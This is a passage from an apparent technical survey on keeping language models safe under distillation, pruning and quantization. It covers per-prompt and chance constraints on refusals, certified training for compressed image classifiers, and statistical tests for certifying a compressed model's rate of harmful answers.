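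The proposed remedy is a Distillation Loss Statement in every distillation paper. Researchers would name the student's intended use, the main score and the other abilities that matter for that use. They would say how they tried to preserve those abilities, which difficult inputs they used to test them, what the student lost, what they did not measure, and why the remaining losses are acceptable. For the Llama student trained with chat markers, they would have to explain why a rise in its HarmBench rate from 12.2% to 39.8% was acceptable in return for more useful answers.

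Wang deliberately sets no thresholds, arguing that a change in refusals might be acceptable in a creative-writing assistant but unacceptable where safety is critical. That is a good argument against using one threshold for every student model, but a developer could still state one for a particular student. Without a stated threshold, researchers can measure the loss first and then decide that it was acceptable.

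The statement also compares the student with its teacher, which is not always the right comparison. Some differences from the teacher are improvements, and Wang asks researchers to identify those. But the Llama student already refused some requests before distillation, and comparing it only with the teacher could miss the loss of those refusals. A limit on the student's own behaviour avoids this. Under a limit of 15% on HarmBench, both students whose format matched the teacher's would have failed, at 29.8% and 39.8%, and the two with mismatched formats would have passed.

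## Limits on harm for each prompt and on the chance of harm

A student that answers 12% of HarmBench requests meets a limit of 15%, even if it answers every request about chemical weapons. A developer can prevent this by limiting harm on each prompt. A weaker option limits the share of prompts on which harm exceeds some level. In 2026, researchers tested both limits while fine-tuning language models. The models were uncompressed, but many compression pipelines include a similar training step.

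### Three limits on ten prompts

Suppose a test contains ten harmful prompts, and the harm on each is the probability that the model answers it. A developer could require that:

- the average harm is at most 10%,
- the harm on every prompt is at most 10% (a pointwise constraint), or
- at most one prompt in ten has harm above 10% (a chance constraint).

| Model | Harm on the ten prompts | Average | Meets average limit | Meets pointwise limit | Meets chance limit |
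|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% on all ten | 8.0% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 1% on nine, 80% on one | 8.9% | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | 1% on seven, 25% on three | 8.2% | Yes | No | No |
| D | 5% on nine, 90% on one | 13.5% | No | No | Yes |

A model that meets the pointwise limit also meets the other two, but a model can meet either of those without meeting the other, as C and D do. The chance limit doesn't depend on the size of a violation, so model B would pass whether its worst prompt were at 11% or 100%. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) avoids choosing a single level by comparing the whole distribution of harm with a reference model's. The new model must exceed each level of harm no more often than the reference does. With A as the reference, B would fail, because one of its prompts is above 10% and none of A's are.

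### Earlier methods with multipliers

These limits grew out of work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers that score well on a learned measure of human preferences. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It maximizes the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost, adjusting a multiplier during training. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) likewise maximizes reward subject to a minimum average safety score.

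A safe answer can have a negative cost, which offsets the positive cost of an unsafe one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe late in Safe RLHF training. It replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) and requires the average to be zero, which is possible only if every answer is safe. This average is never negative, so under the usual update rule the multiplier can rise but never fall.

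The cost model can also be wrong. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that a cost model trained on comparisons has to rate one of two answers as more harmful, even when both are harmless. The paper instead trains its cost model on safety labels, but returns to a fixed penalty.

Updating the multiplier throughout training can be unstable. Huang, Li and colleagues, who developed MoCAN (compared with SafeSteer in the previous section), calculate it in advance in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. If training maximizes reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, the ideal model has a known form: it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp((reward − λ × harm)/β), where λ is the multiplier, and rescales. The best λ can therefore be calculated from answers that the starting model has already written.

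Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer with probability 20% and a safe one with probability 80%. The harmful answer has a reward of 1 and a harm of 1, the safe one has 0 for both, and β is 1. Without a limit, the ideal model would give the harmful answer 40% of the time. To limit this to 5%, the weight on harm, λ, must satisfy 0.05/0.95 = 0.25 × e^(1 − λ), which gives λ = 2.56. The developer then trains once with that weight.

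This calculation assumes that the model can produce any distribution of answers. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods of this kind do not reach the optimum for a real network, and that ordinary primal-dual training often fails to converge. Zhang, Li and colleagues alternate between training the model with the multiplier fixed and updating the multiplier. They prove that the result falls short of the optimum by at most an amount that depends on what the network can represent. A 4-bit model can represent less, so a multiplier calculated for the ideal model may be wrong for the 4-bit model.

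### A minimum chance of refusal on every harmful prompt

All of these methods except the one with clipped costs limit an average. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie and colleagues set limits for each prompt. They started from a Llama-7B model that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 long instructions and answers, and that refused none of the harmful test prompts. The problem is

minimize E_harmless[KL(p(·|x) ‖ p₀(·|x))]

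subject to p(refusal|x) ≥ ε_U for every harmful prompt x,

and p(refusal|x) ≤ ε_H for every harmless prompt x.

Here p₀ is the starting model and p is the model in training. The objective preserves the starting model's useful answers, and the limit on harmless prompts guards against over-refusal.

"Refusal" means a particular standard refusal, and in practice the limits apply to its average log probability per token. One minimum tested was −0.24, which requires the tokens' probabilities to have a geometric mean of at least 79%. This means a ten-token refusal must have a probability of at least 9%, and a twenty-token refusal at least 0.8%. These are probabilities of one exact wording, so they are not directly equivalent to a refusal rate.

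Every training prompt has its own multiplier. If one prompt falls short of its limit by 0.3 and another exceeds its limit by 0.3, the average shortfall is zero, so a single shared multiplier would not change. With separate multipliers, the failing prompt's multiplier rises while the other stays at zero. This adds only one stored number per prompt and takes almost no extra computation.

Some prompts may be mislabelled or impossible to reconcile with the objective, and their multipliers would keep growing. Hounie and colleagues therefore also tested a relaxed version, which lets each prompt exceed its limit by an amount u with a penalty of βu². A smaller β allows larger violations.

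The table gives the main results. The refusal column covers held-out prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and harmless exchanges. A classifier judged whether answers to a different set of prompts were harmless. Usefulness is the win rate against the starting model, where 50% means no change.

| Limit | Refusals (%) | Harmless answers (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.0 | 29.9 | 50.0 |
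| Average, −0.32 | 39.7 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| Average, −0.28 | 70.0 | 88.0 | 44.2 |
| Average, −0.24 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 41.2 |
| Every prompt | 99.8 | 96.6 | 45.0 |
| Every prompt, relaxed (β = 20) | 73.0 | 76.6 | 46.8 |
| Every prompt, relaxed (β = 5) | 21.0 | 45.8 | 49.9 |

When models refused nearly every harmful prompt, usefulness fell by 5 points with the pointwise limit and by 8.8 with the average limit. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hounie and colleagues elsewhere report a harmless rate of 78% for the same average-limit setting, with a spread of 30 points. The effect is clearer among the worst 5% of test examples, where the average constraint loss was 0.09 with pointwise limits and 0.31 with an average limit. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, tightening the average limit still left large violations.

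An answer counted as a refusal if it began with one of a few stock phrases. A model can learn to use these phrases without becoming safer in other ways, so the classifier's harmless rate is a useful check. Over-refusal is harder to judge, because the limit on harmless prompts covered ordinary instructions, and Hounie and colleagues did not use a dedicated test of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

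The method also failed on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, where the limits changed the model's behaviour on training examples but left it almost unchanged on test examples, much as in the pruned image classifiers. The researchers then switched to BeaverTails, which they describe as larger because it has 330,000 question-and-answer pairs. But they kept only examples on which more than two annotators agreed unanimously, and took 4,200 from each of three categories: violence, financial crime and privacy violations. That left about 12,000 for training, so the improvement may come more from cleaner labels or a narrower range of harms than from the amount of data.

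### What can hold for unseen prompts

In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) study what a developer can guarantee for prompts outside the training data. They adapt the PACC definition from the theory of average limits. Their version requires the model to meet the limit on at least a share 1 − ε of the population, so the guarantee for a pointwise constraint is a chance constraint.

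For average limits, it helps if every model's averages on the sample are close to its averages on the population, but Boero and colleagues show with an example that this is not enough for pointwise limits. Their example minimizes (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x in a population between 0 and 1. Since some values of x are arbitrarily close to zero, the solution is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. A learner with only a sample will set θ to the smallest x in it.

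If x is uniformly distributed, θ falls to about 0.001 after 1,000 examples. If values near zero are so rare that the chance of x falling below t is roughly e^(−1/t), θ is still about 0.145 after 1,000 examples and 0.072 after a million. With 1,000 examples, only about one new value in 1,000 breaks the limit in either case. But in the second case, the loss appears to be 0.73, when full compliance would raise it to 1. A few rare prompts can make the loss required to meet a limit much higher than the loss estimated from the training data.

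The multipliers indicate where this may happen. A prompt's ideal multiplier is the effect of its limit on the best achievable loss, divided by how often the prompt occurs. If no multiplier exceeds γ, the sample and population values of the dual problem differ by at most

2ζ₀ + γζ

with high probability, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors for the loss and the constraint. With both at 0.01, the bound is 0.07 for γ = 5 and 1.02 for γ = 100.

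A developer can enforce this condition by capping the multipliers at γ. Boero and colleagues prove that this is the dual of a problem in which each prompt may exceed its limit, with a penalty of γ per unit of excess. The cap tends to relax the limits on a few prompts and leave the others unchanged. This helps if those few are mislabelled, but they may also be rare and dangerous requests that the developer wanted to cover.

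For neural networks, the bound also includes an approximation term, as it does for average limits, but here the term depends on the largest error on any input. The theory again guarantees only that at least one solution of the dual problem nearly meets the limits.

They trained a classifier to predict whether a team of AI agents will solve a programming task. One of the two sources of tasks was much rarer in the training data, and its examples received larger multipliers. Training with capped multipliers raised accuracy on the rarer source by 10.0% relative to ordinary training and lowered accuracy on the other by 0.7%.

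### Limiting how often safe answers become less likely

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, allow a small share of violations from the start. They use a set of prompts paired with safe answers. For each pair, they define the degradation Δ as the fall in the safe answer's log probability since fine-tuning began, and require

P(Δ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α.

With the paper's settings of τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, at least 95% of the safe answers must keep at least 90% of their original probability.

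As a surrogate for the violation rate, they use the average of max(0, 1 + β(Δ − τ)). This expression is at least 1 for every violation, so keeping its average below α also keeps the violation rate below α. They set β to 10, which reduces the expression to 10 × max(0, Δ), so the chance constraint becomes a limit of 0.005 on the average of max(0, Δ).

This complicates their argument that average limits cannot control how often violations occur. The argument holds for an ordinary average of Δ, in which improvements on some examples can cancel losses on others. But when negative values count as zero, an average of at most 0.005 guarantees that no more than 0.005/0.1 = 5% of examples exceed 0.1. This limit is also stricter than the original requirement. One degradation of 0.06 among ten examples makes the average at least 0.006, which breaks the limit even though 0.06 is below τ.

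They enforce the limit by correcting each training step. Let g be the surrogate minus α, so g ≤ 0 means the limit holds. If the proposed step direction d would raise g too quickly, the method replaces it with the closest direction that satisfies

∇g · d ≤ −κg,

where κ controls how quickly training may use up the remaining slack. Suppose the fine-tuning loss calls for a step in the direction (3, 1), ∇g is (1, 0) and κ is 2. At g = 0, the corrected direction is (0, 1), which makes no move towards violation. With slack, at g = −0.5, it is (1, 1). If the limit is already broken, at g = 0.5, it is (−1, 1), which moves back towards compliance.

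A multiplier reacts only after a violation, whereas this correction is meant to prevent violations throughout training. The guarantee requires exact values of g and its gradient, and the theory describes continuous movement rather than separate steps. In practice, each step used ten safety examples, and Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that sampling noise can cause violations. They suggest adding a safety margin. They report harmful-answer rates on new prompts, which don't directly show whether the limit held throughout training.

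The main test used 1,000 fine-tuning examples, half of them harmful. The table gives results for Qwen-3.5-4B on film reviews (SST-2) and school mathematics (GSM8K). SafeGrad removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety, and SafeLoRA projects the finished adapter onto safe directions.

| Fine-tuning | SST-2: harmful (%) | SST-2: accuracy (%) | GSM8K: harmful (%) | GSM8K: accuracy (%) |
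|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 35.0 | 94.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary | 54.6 | 97.3 | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| SafeGrad | 44.5 | 96.7 | 49.5 | 54.2 |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3 | 95.2 | 35.8 | 13.5 |
| Chance constraint | 34.0 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

The constraint kept the rate of harmful answers near its starting level. It reduced accuracy on film reviews only slightly, but the model learned much less in mathematics than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

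However, the starting model can itself be unsafe. An initial stage of safety training had raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-answer rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the constrained models' rates stayed between 77.6% and 79.4%. The constraint also failed to preserve the safety of a Qwen-3.5-4B model that started with a harmful-answer rate of 20.4%. Its rate rose to between 34.7% and 37.8%, depending on the task. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the likelihood of the stored safe answers does not fully measure a model's safety, and that a safer starting model may need a smaller τ.

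The correction roughly doubles the time per step, because it needs a separate gradient for the constraint. A primal-dual version avoids this by combining the two gradients, which makes it about as fast as training with a fixed penalty. After Qwen-3.5-4B was trained on mathematics, 38.0% of its answers were harmful with the primal-dual version and 30.3% with the correction. But accuracy was only 15.5% and 14.0%, so neither model had learned the task. The rates of harmful answers were 34.6% and 32.4% after training on news classification, and 31.1% and 31.7% after training on film reviews. Those differences are small for a test of 700 prompts, so the faster version may be good enough.

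### Applying these limits during compression

Neither Hounie and colleagues nor Entesari and Fazlyab tested a quantized, pruned or distilled model. Some parts of their methods should still carry over.

In quantization-aware training, the program can measure the rounded model's probability of refusal and use it to update each prompt's multiplier. The step correction is less suitable because it uses the gradient to predict how a step will change the constraint, and rounding makes that gradient zero almost everywhere. The correction would lose its guarantee, so a primal-dual method would be a more natural choice.

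Pruning may already have made the model stop refusing harmful requests before retraining begins. The developer should therefore measure degradation from the original model, because a constraint measured from the pruned model would preserve that damage. The correction can then push the pruned model back towards the limit, but it cannot guarantee compliance throughout training because the model starts in violation.

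Distillation fits the pointwise method most easily. The method's objective already minimizes divergence from another model on harmless prompts, and that model could be a larger teacher. A limit on degradation relative to the teacher would work less well, because a small student usually assigns lower probability to any long answer. If the student's log probability is 0.01 lower per token, the degradation on a 200-token safe answer is 2, which is twenty times the tolerance of 0.1, even if the student still refuses reliably.

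The order of training and quantization also matters. Both groups trained adapters on 16-bit models, and rounding the weights afterwards could break limits that held during training. A developer could instead quantize the model first, then train the adapter on it under the constraints. The adapter would have to stay separate at its own precision, since merging it into the weights would require rounding them again.

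## Certifying or testing the compressed model against a stated bound

Pruned image classifiers stayed within their limits during training but exceeded them on new images, and rounding a finished model's weights can also push it past a limit. Any guarantee about the released model must therefore come from checking that model. For a small image classifier, a verification program can sometimes prove that no slight change to a given image will change the classifier's answer. For a language model, the developer can test a random sample of prompts and calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

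### What a certificate proves about one image

An attacker can often make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. A classifier is certifiably robust on an image if it gives the correct answer for every version in which no colour value changes by more than r. With r = 2/255, each value may change by up to two of the 255 steps between dark and bright. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so nobody can test every combination of changes.

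A verifier computes the range of values each neuron can output. Suppose a neuron subtracts its second input from its first, the inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, and each may vary by up to 0.1. The output is normally 0.2, but it can range from 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The verifier passes these ranges through every layer. If the lowest score in the correct class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, the verifier certifies the image. The ranges are often wider than necessary, so a verifier may fail to certify a robust image, but it never certifies a fragile one.

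Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. The certification covers only small changes to those images, not rotations or images outside the test set.

### Training on several compressed copies

Compression can destroy this robustness. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, try to prevent that with a method called CACTUS. For pruning, each training step works as follows:

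1. Copy the current network and remove 25%, 50% or 75% of the copy's weights, choosing the share at random.
2. For the full network and the pruned copy, compute λ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − λ) times a loss on deliberately altered images.
3. Average the two totals and update the weights that both networks share.

The average does not protect each copy separately. This is a fixed penalty, because the weight λ follows a schedule chosen in advance and the problem includes no minimum certified accuracy. The loss on altered images covers only part of the allowed range of changes, which makes training more effective but means that a low loss is not a proof. Proof requires the verifier to check the compressed network after training.

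Quantization needs a different approach because rounding blocks the gradient. On a grid with spacing s, no weight is further than s/2 from a grid value. Rounding with s = 0.10 therefore moves a weight by at most 0.05. Xu and Singh therefore search for the shift of the weights that does the most damage, allowing each weight to move by up to η, and train the network to have a low loss after that shift. If s/2 ≤ η, the rounded network is one of the shifted networks, so its loss cannot exceed the worst case. (Their main text asks for s ≤ η, but the proof needs only s ≤ 2η.)

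This argument requires the exact worst shift, but a gradient search finds only a bad one. The experiments also suggest that the argument isn't the full explanation. If a network's weights lie between −1 and 1, 8-bit rounding moves each one by at most 0.004, so η = 0.1 should be more than enough. Yet on CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255, certified accuracy at 8 bits was 16.7% with η = 0.1 and 28.8% with η = 0.25, the value Xu and Singh adopted.

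The table compares CACTUS with SABR, a certified training method that ignores compression. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes. CACTUS used separate networks for pruning and quantization. The uncompressed rows for MNIST and CIFAR-10 give results for the network used for pruning.

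| Dataset and allowed change | Compression | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | None | 98.8 / 93.4 | 98.7 / 93.2 |
| | 70% of weights removed | 92.9 / 80.4 | 97.8 / 90.3 |
| | 8-bit | 88.3 / 15.2 | 96.1 / 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | None | 79.2 / 62.8 | 78.3 / 61.9 |
| | 70% removed | 73.3 / 57.3 | 79.3 / 64.7 |
| | 8-bit | 68.3 / 17.9 | 71.2 / 58.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | None | 52.4 / 35.1 | 52.0 / 34.8 |
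| | 70% removed | 50.0 / 31.7 | 51.9 / 32.5 |
| | 8-bit | 42.2 / 1.1 | 49.4 / 28.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 4/255 | None | 32.5 / 18.7 | 31.8 / 18.2 |
| | 70% removed | 25.5 / 12.8 | 28.7 / 15.2 |
| | 8-bit | 29.3 / 16.5 | 30.8 / 17.3 |

CACTUS slightly reduces the full network's accuracy but preserves more of it after compression. Some of the differences are small. On CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255 and 70% of weights removed, certified accuracy improves by 0.7 points, which is smaller than the variation of about 1.1 points between runs.

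The largest gains, at 8 bits, are harder to trust. SABR's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255 also fell from 35.1% to 12.1% in a 16-bit floating-point format, which changes most weights by less than 0.05%. Such small changes rarely affect a network, so something else in the conversion may have lowered the baseline's accuracy. QA-IBP, a method designed for 8-bit networks, is a better comparison. In Xu and Singh's own reproduction, it reached 20.8% with r = 8/255 and 56.9% with r = 2/255, so CACTUS was ahead by 8.1 and 1.4 points.

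A developer has to know in advance which kind of compression to expect. The network trained for pruning had a certified accuracy of only 21.6% when quantized to 8 bits. A network trained for both reached 27.5% at 8 bits and 31.2% with 70% of its weights removed, slightly below the specialised networks. Training for pruning took 416 minutes and training for quantization took 365, compared with 296 for SABR.

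*Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is a forerunner that sets true constraints, though on model size. It minimizes the loss on altered images subject to a maximum number of nonzero weights and at most 2ᵇ distinct nonzero values in each weight matrix. The algorithm alternates between these two limits because satisfying both at once is difficult. In one test at a thousandth of the original size, the network classified 73.1% of attacked images correctly, against 69.5% for a robust network that was pruned and then retrained. Gui and colleagues measured robustness by attacking the networks, so a stronger attack might lower these figures, a possibility that a certificate would rule out.

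### Why refusals have no such certificate

An image certificate depends on a precise description of the allowed changes to the image. Harmful requests have no equivalent description, because a user can reword a request, translate it or hide it in a story. A limit on how far each word's internal representation may move would cover almost none of these changes.

The correct outcome is also harder to define. A verifier for images only has to compare the scores of a few classes, whereas the harm in an answer depends on its whole text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the exact probability of a harmful answer as incomputable in general, even for one prompt. Sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero, because well-trained models rarely give harmful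 answers. The paper's method steers generation towards harmful answers to get a higher lower bound. This bound can prove that a model exceeds a safety limit, but proving that a model stays within the limit requires an upper bound.

The size of language models also makes them harder to verify. Even for the image network ResNet-18, Xu and Singh switched to a less exact verifier because the complete one did not scale.

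*BEAVER* (2025) comes closest to a certificate for language models. It computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a given prompt produces an output a program can recognise, such as an email address from a leaked collection. To cover prompts in general, it samples some and calculates a confidence interval. A developer who wants to limit harmful answers can use this sampling method without the verifier.

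### Treating each compression setting as a hypothesis

The standard framework for this is Learn Then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learn then Test*. It applies to any finished model with adjustable settings. For a quantized language model, the procedure would be:

1. List the candidate settings, such as copies at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits.
2. For each copy, assume that its true rate of harmful answers exceeds the tolerance ε.
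3. Test the copy on a random sample of prompts, and calculate the p-value, which is the highest probability of so few failures if the assumption were true.
4. Keep the copies whose p-values are low enough, after allowing for the number of copies tested.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every copy that remains meets the limit. The developer can then deploy the smallest or most accurate of them, even if they used the same data to choose it. If none remains, the developer cannot certify any copy. The guarantee does not depend on the number of weights, because the developer finishes each copy before the test begins. This is a large advantage over the training-time guarantees, but it requires that the test prompts were not used in calibration or training.

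Suppose the limit is 5% and a copy gives 20 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts. The simplest p-value uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1:

p = exp(−2n(ε − observed rate)²) = exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.03²) = 0.17.

Plain Hoeffding is so loose here that the copy would fail at a δ of 5%, although its observed rate is less than half the limit. But each answer is either harmful or not, so the number of failures has a binomial distribution. If the true rate were 5%, there would be 50 failures on average, and the probability of 20 or fewer would be about 0.0000008, so the copy passes easily. For scores that take intermediate values, Angelopoulos and colleagues combine two sharper inequalities, which here gives about 0.000002.

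### How many prompts a test needs

If a model's true failure rate is 5%, the probability that it passes n prompts without a failure is 0.95ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 prompts without a failure are enough to certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence. The table gives the number of prompts needed for other limits and for one or two failures.

| Limit | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
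|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

König and colleagues' distillation experiment used 100 harmful prompts, which are too few to certify even a 5% limit on how often a student model answers such prompts if it answers two of them. Certifying a separate limit for each group of people or type of harm requires enough examples for each one.

A model can also easily fail the smallest test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1%, it has only a 55% chance of answering 59 prompts without a failure. With 181 prompts, the developer can allow up to four failures at the same confidence level, and the model's chance of passing rises to about 96%.

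The developer has to fix the number of prompts in advance. Adding prompts until the result looks good raises the chance of certifying a bad model, and so does repairing a failed copy and testing it again on the same prompts. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026), a monograph on these methods, describes alternative tests that remain valid no matter when the developer stops testing.

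Errors in judging the answers also affect the result. If a judge model misses a tenth of the harmful answers, a certified limit of 5% on the rate of flagged answers allows a true harmful rate of about 5.6%. Farzaneh and Simeone cover methods that correct for this by combining many machine labels with fewer human ones.

### Many settings and several limits

Suppose a developer tests 20 copies that all exceed the limit very slightly, using separate prompts and a 5% threshold for each. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below δ by dividing δ by the number of copies, so each copy needs a p-value of at most 0.0025. A copy with no failures then needs 117 prompts to pass instead of 59. The copies can share the same prompts, because the correction does not require independent results.

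Testing in a fixed order avoids the correction. The developer might test the copies at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits in turn, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first that fails. A mistake is possible only if the first copy that truly exceeds the limit passes, and the probability of that is at most 5%. The developer must choose the order without looking at the test results. 4-bit methods vary greatly in how well they preserve refusals, so with a poor order, a bad GPTQ copy could end the sequence before a good copy is tested. Running a separate sequence for each method, and dividing the 5% among the sequences, reduces this risk.

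Testing a copy against several limits requires no further correction. The developer calculates a p-value for each limit and uses the largest. If a copy has a p-value of 0.001 for harmful answers and 0.03 for over-refusal, its combined p-value is 0.03. A copy that refuses everything would therefore fail on over-refusal, however safe it looked otherwise. A copy that breaks a limit can be certified only if the test for that limit gives a low p-value by chance, which has a probability of at most δ.

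### Pareto Testing

In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) consider 6,480 combinations of three settings for speeding up BERT, a language model they trained for text classification. The settings are how many attention heads to remove, how many input words to drop and how early to stop computing. Only removing attention heads makes the model permanently smaller.

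The method divides the examples in two. It uses the first part to find the combinations that no other beats on both cost and accuracy. For instance, a combination with 70% of the original cost and a 4% loss of accuracy is dropped if another has 60% of the cost and a 3% loss. It then ranks the remaining combinations from most to least likely to meet the limit and tests them in that order on the second part. The guarantee still holds because the search didn't use the second part.

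Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested this on five tasks, with limits on lost accuracy from 2.5% to 20% and a δ of 10%. On every task and at every limit, their method found combinations that needed less computation than those found by the other guaranteed methods. On a question-answering task, choosing the combination that needed the least computation among those that appeared to meet the limit broke the limit in more than 10% of trials. On another task, they also limited the loss for the worst-affected class to 15%, so the method can handle the kind of group limit that pruning researchers tried to enforce in training.

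The measure of lost accuracy is stricter than usual because it counts only correct answers that become wrong, so gains on some inputs cannot offset losses on others.

Testing a range of settings also makes it more likely that a developer who rejects one compressed model will have another to deploy. But if every 4-bit copy answers too many harmful requests, the developer has to change the training or use more bits.

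### Uses on language models

No published work appears to use Learn Then Test to choose a language model's bit width subject to a limit on harmful answers. Farzaneh and Simeone list weight precision among the settings a developer could select this way, but their worked examples concern images, wireless networks and prompts.

The nearest safety application is *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which selects the instructions for a language model that screens incoming attacks. It calculates an exact upper bound on the share of attacks missed, using examples not used to write the instructions. This Clopper–Pearson bound inverts the binomial test to give the lowest limit that a result can support. For 20 failures in 1,000, the bound is about 2.9%. The same calculation would work for a set of quantized copies.

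A guarantee can be of little help when the model is unreliable. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares several statistical bounds on 716 configurations of language models. Even with a permitted error of 30%, the best bound certified only 16% of configurations for finding names in text, 11% for classification and 8% for answering questions. Nearly all were certified for the simpler task of producing structured data.

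*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) applies risk control to 32-layer models that stop computing once they are confident enough. The models were often confident in wrong answers in their early layers, so no confidence threshold allowed early stopping while preserving performance, and the researchers had to rule out stopping before layer 16. They also replaced the test labels with arbitrary ones because the models had memorised the originals. Memorised test prompts would similarly make a refusal test too optimistic.

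### Attacks unlike the test prompts

All these guarantees assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that each test prompt is an independent draw. A thousand prompts made by rewording 50 requests contain much less information than a thousand separate requests. Attackers also search for prompts that work. If every rewording of a request had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

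New attacks can raise a model's rate of answering harmful requests well above the certified limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and a model just meets it on requests like those in the test, but answers every harmful request that uses a new jailbreak. If a tenth of harmful requests use that jailbreak, the overall rate becomes 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

A developer can partly address this by making the attack part of the test. A program could reword each harmful request 100 times, and the developer would count the request as a failure if any version succeeded. Testing 59 requests would then take 5,900 answers. A result without failures would certify that this program succeeds on fewer than 5% of similar requests, but it would not cover a more effective program.

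### Comparing a copy with the original

A developer may instead want to show that compression has not made a model worse. When the original and compressed models receive the same prompts, only the prompts on which they differ are informative. Suppose both models receive 1,000 harmful requests, and the compressed model answers 40 that the original refused and refuses 20 that the original answered. If compression had no overall effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability of at least 40 harmful changes out of 60 would be 0.7%.

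*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this test for accuracy. The paper found a drop of 0.79 points in one quantized Llama model, with a p-value of about 0.00002, and reports that the method can detect drops as small as 0.3 points. It also recommends leaving out questions whose answers are unlikely to change, since these add computation but no evidence. A test of refusals would therefore concentrate on borderline requests, and a developer could not use the same prompts to estimate how often the model gives harmful answers in ordinary use.

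Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, because the test may be too small. Amogh Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, therefore recommends stating a margin in advance and testing whether the difference is provably smaller. For a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success when the models are truly equal, the number of prompts is

n = (2.49 / margin)² × share of prompts on which the models differ.

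If the original and compressed models differ on 10% of prompts, a test with a margin of 2 percentage points requires about 1,550 prompts. The 520 harmful requests in AdvBench would be enough only if the models differed on at most 3.4% of them.

*Steering Under Compression* (2026), an example of this approach, set a margin of 3 points before comparing how much steering reduces models' ability at 8 bits, 4 bits and full precision. It allowed three verdicts: equivalent, meaningfully worse and inconclusive. Without the third, a small safety test with no significant result would look like a pass.

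### What developers report

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, from research papers, official model cards and vendors' documentation. None of the claims came with a margin stated in advance or with the individual results needed to check it. In a separate set of 309 comparisons from one vendor's releases, 78% were too small either to establish equivalence within 2 points or to detect a difference. These findings concern accuracy, not how often developers test refusals in the low-precision versions they release.

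Accuracy tests cannot replace such a test. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B best preserved its accuracy on one medical test at 4 bits but had the largest fall in refusals of harmful medical requests (17.8%). The study recommends a separate safety audit for each model and task instead of rules based on the number of bits.

Some models have no high-precision release to compare with. As Kübler and colleagues note, OpenAI released gpt-oss in a 4-bit format from the start, so any test of the released weights tests the low-precision model. For other models, outsiders often make the quantized copies, and the original developer's safety results do not cover those copies.

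A test result applies only to the particular copy tested, not to others made with the same method and number of bits. When Singh changed only the random sample of calibration text, the ranking of GPTQ and AWQ copies reversed in 5 of 8 comparisons. Results also depend on the scoring rule. A different rule for extracting the final answer from the same responses raised one model's score on school mathematics problems from 23% to 57%. The choice of refusal phrases to search for could cause similar shifts in safety tests.

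A model card could report most of this in a few lines. For example, a developer could set a 2% limit on harmful answers, test the exact file it will release on 2,000 harmful requests drawn at random from a named collection, and find 24 harmful answers. The card would give those numbers, the scoring rule and the 95% upper bound, which is about 1.7%. The developer could publish the verdict on each request but withhold the harmful answers, and anyone with the file could then repeat the test.
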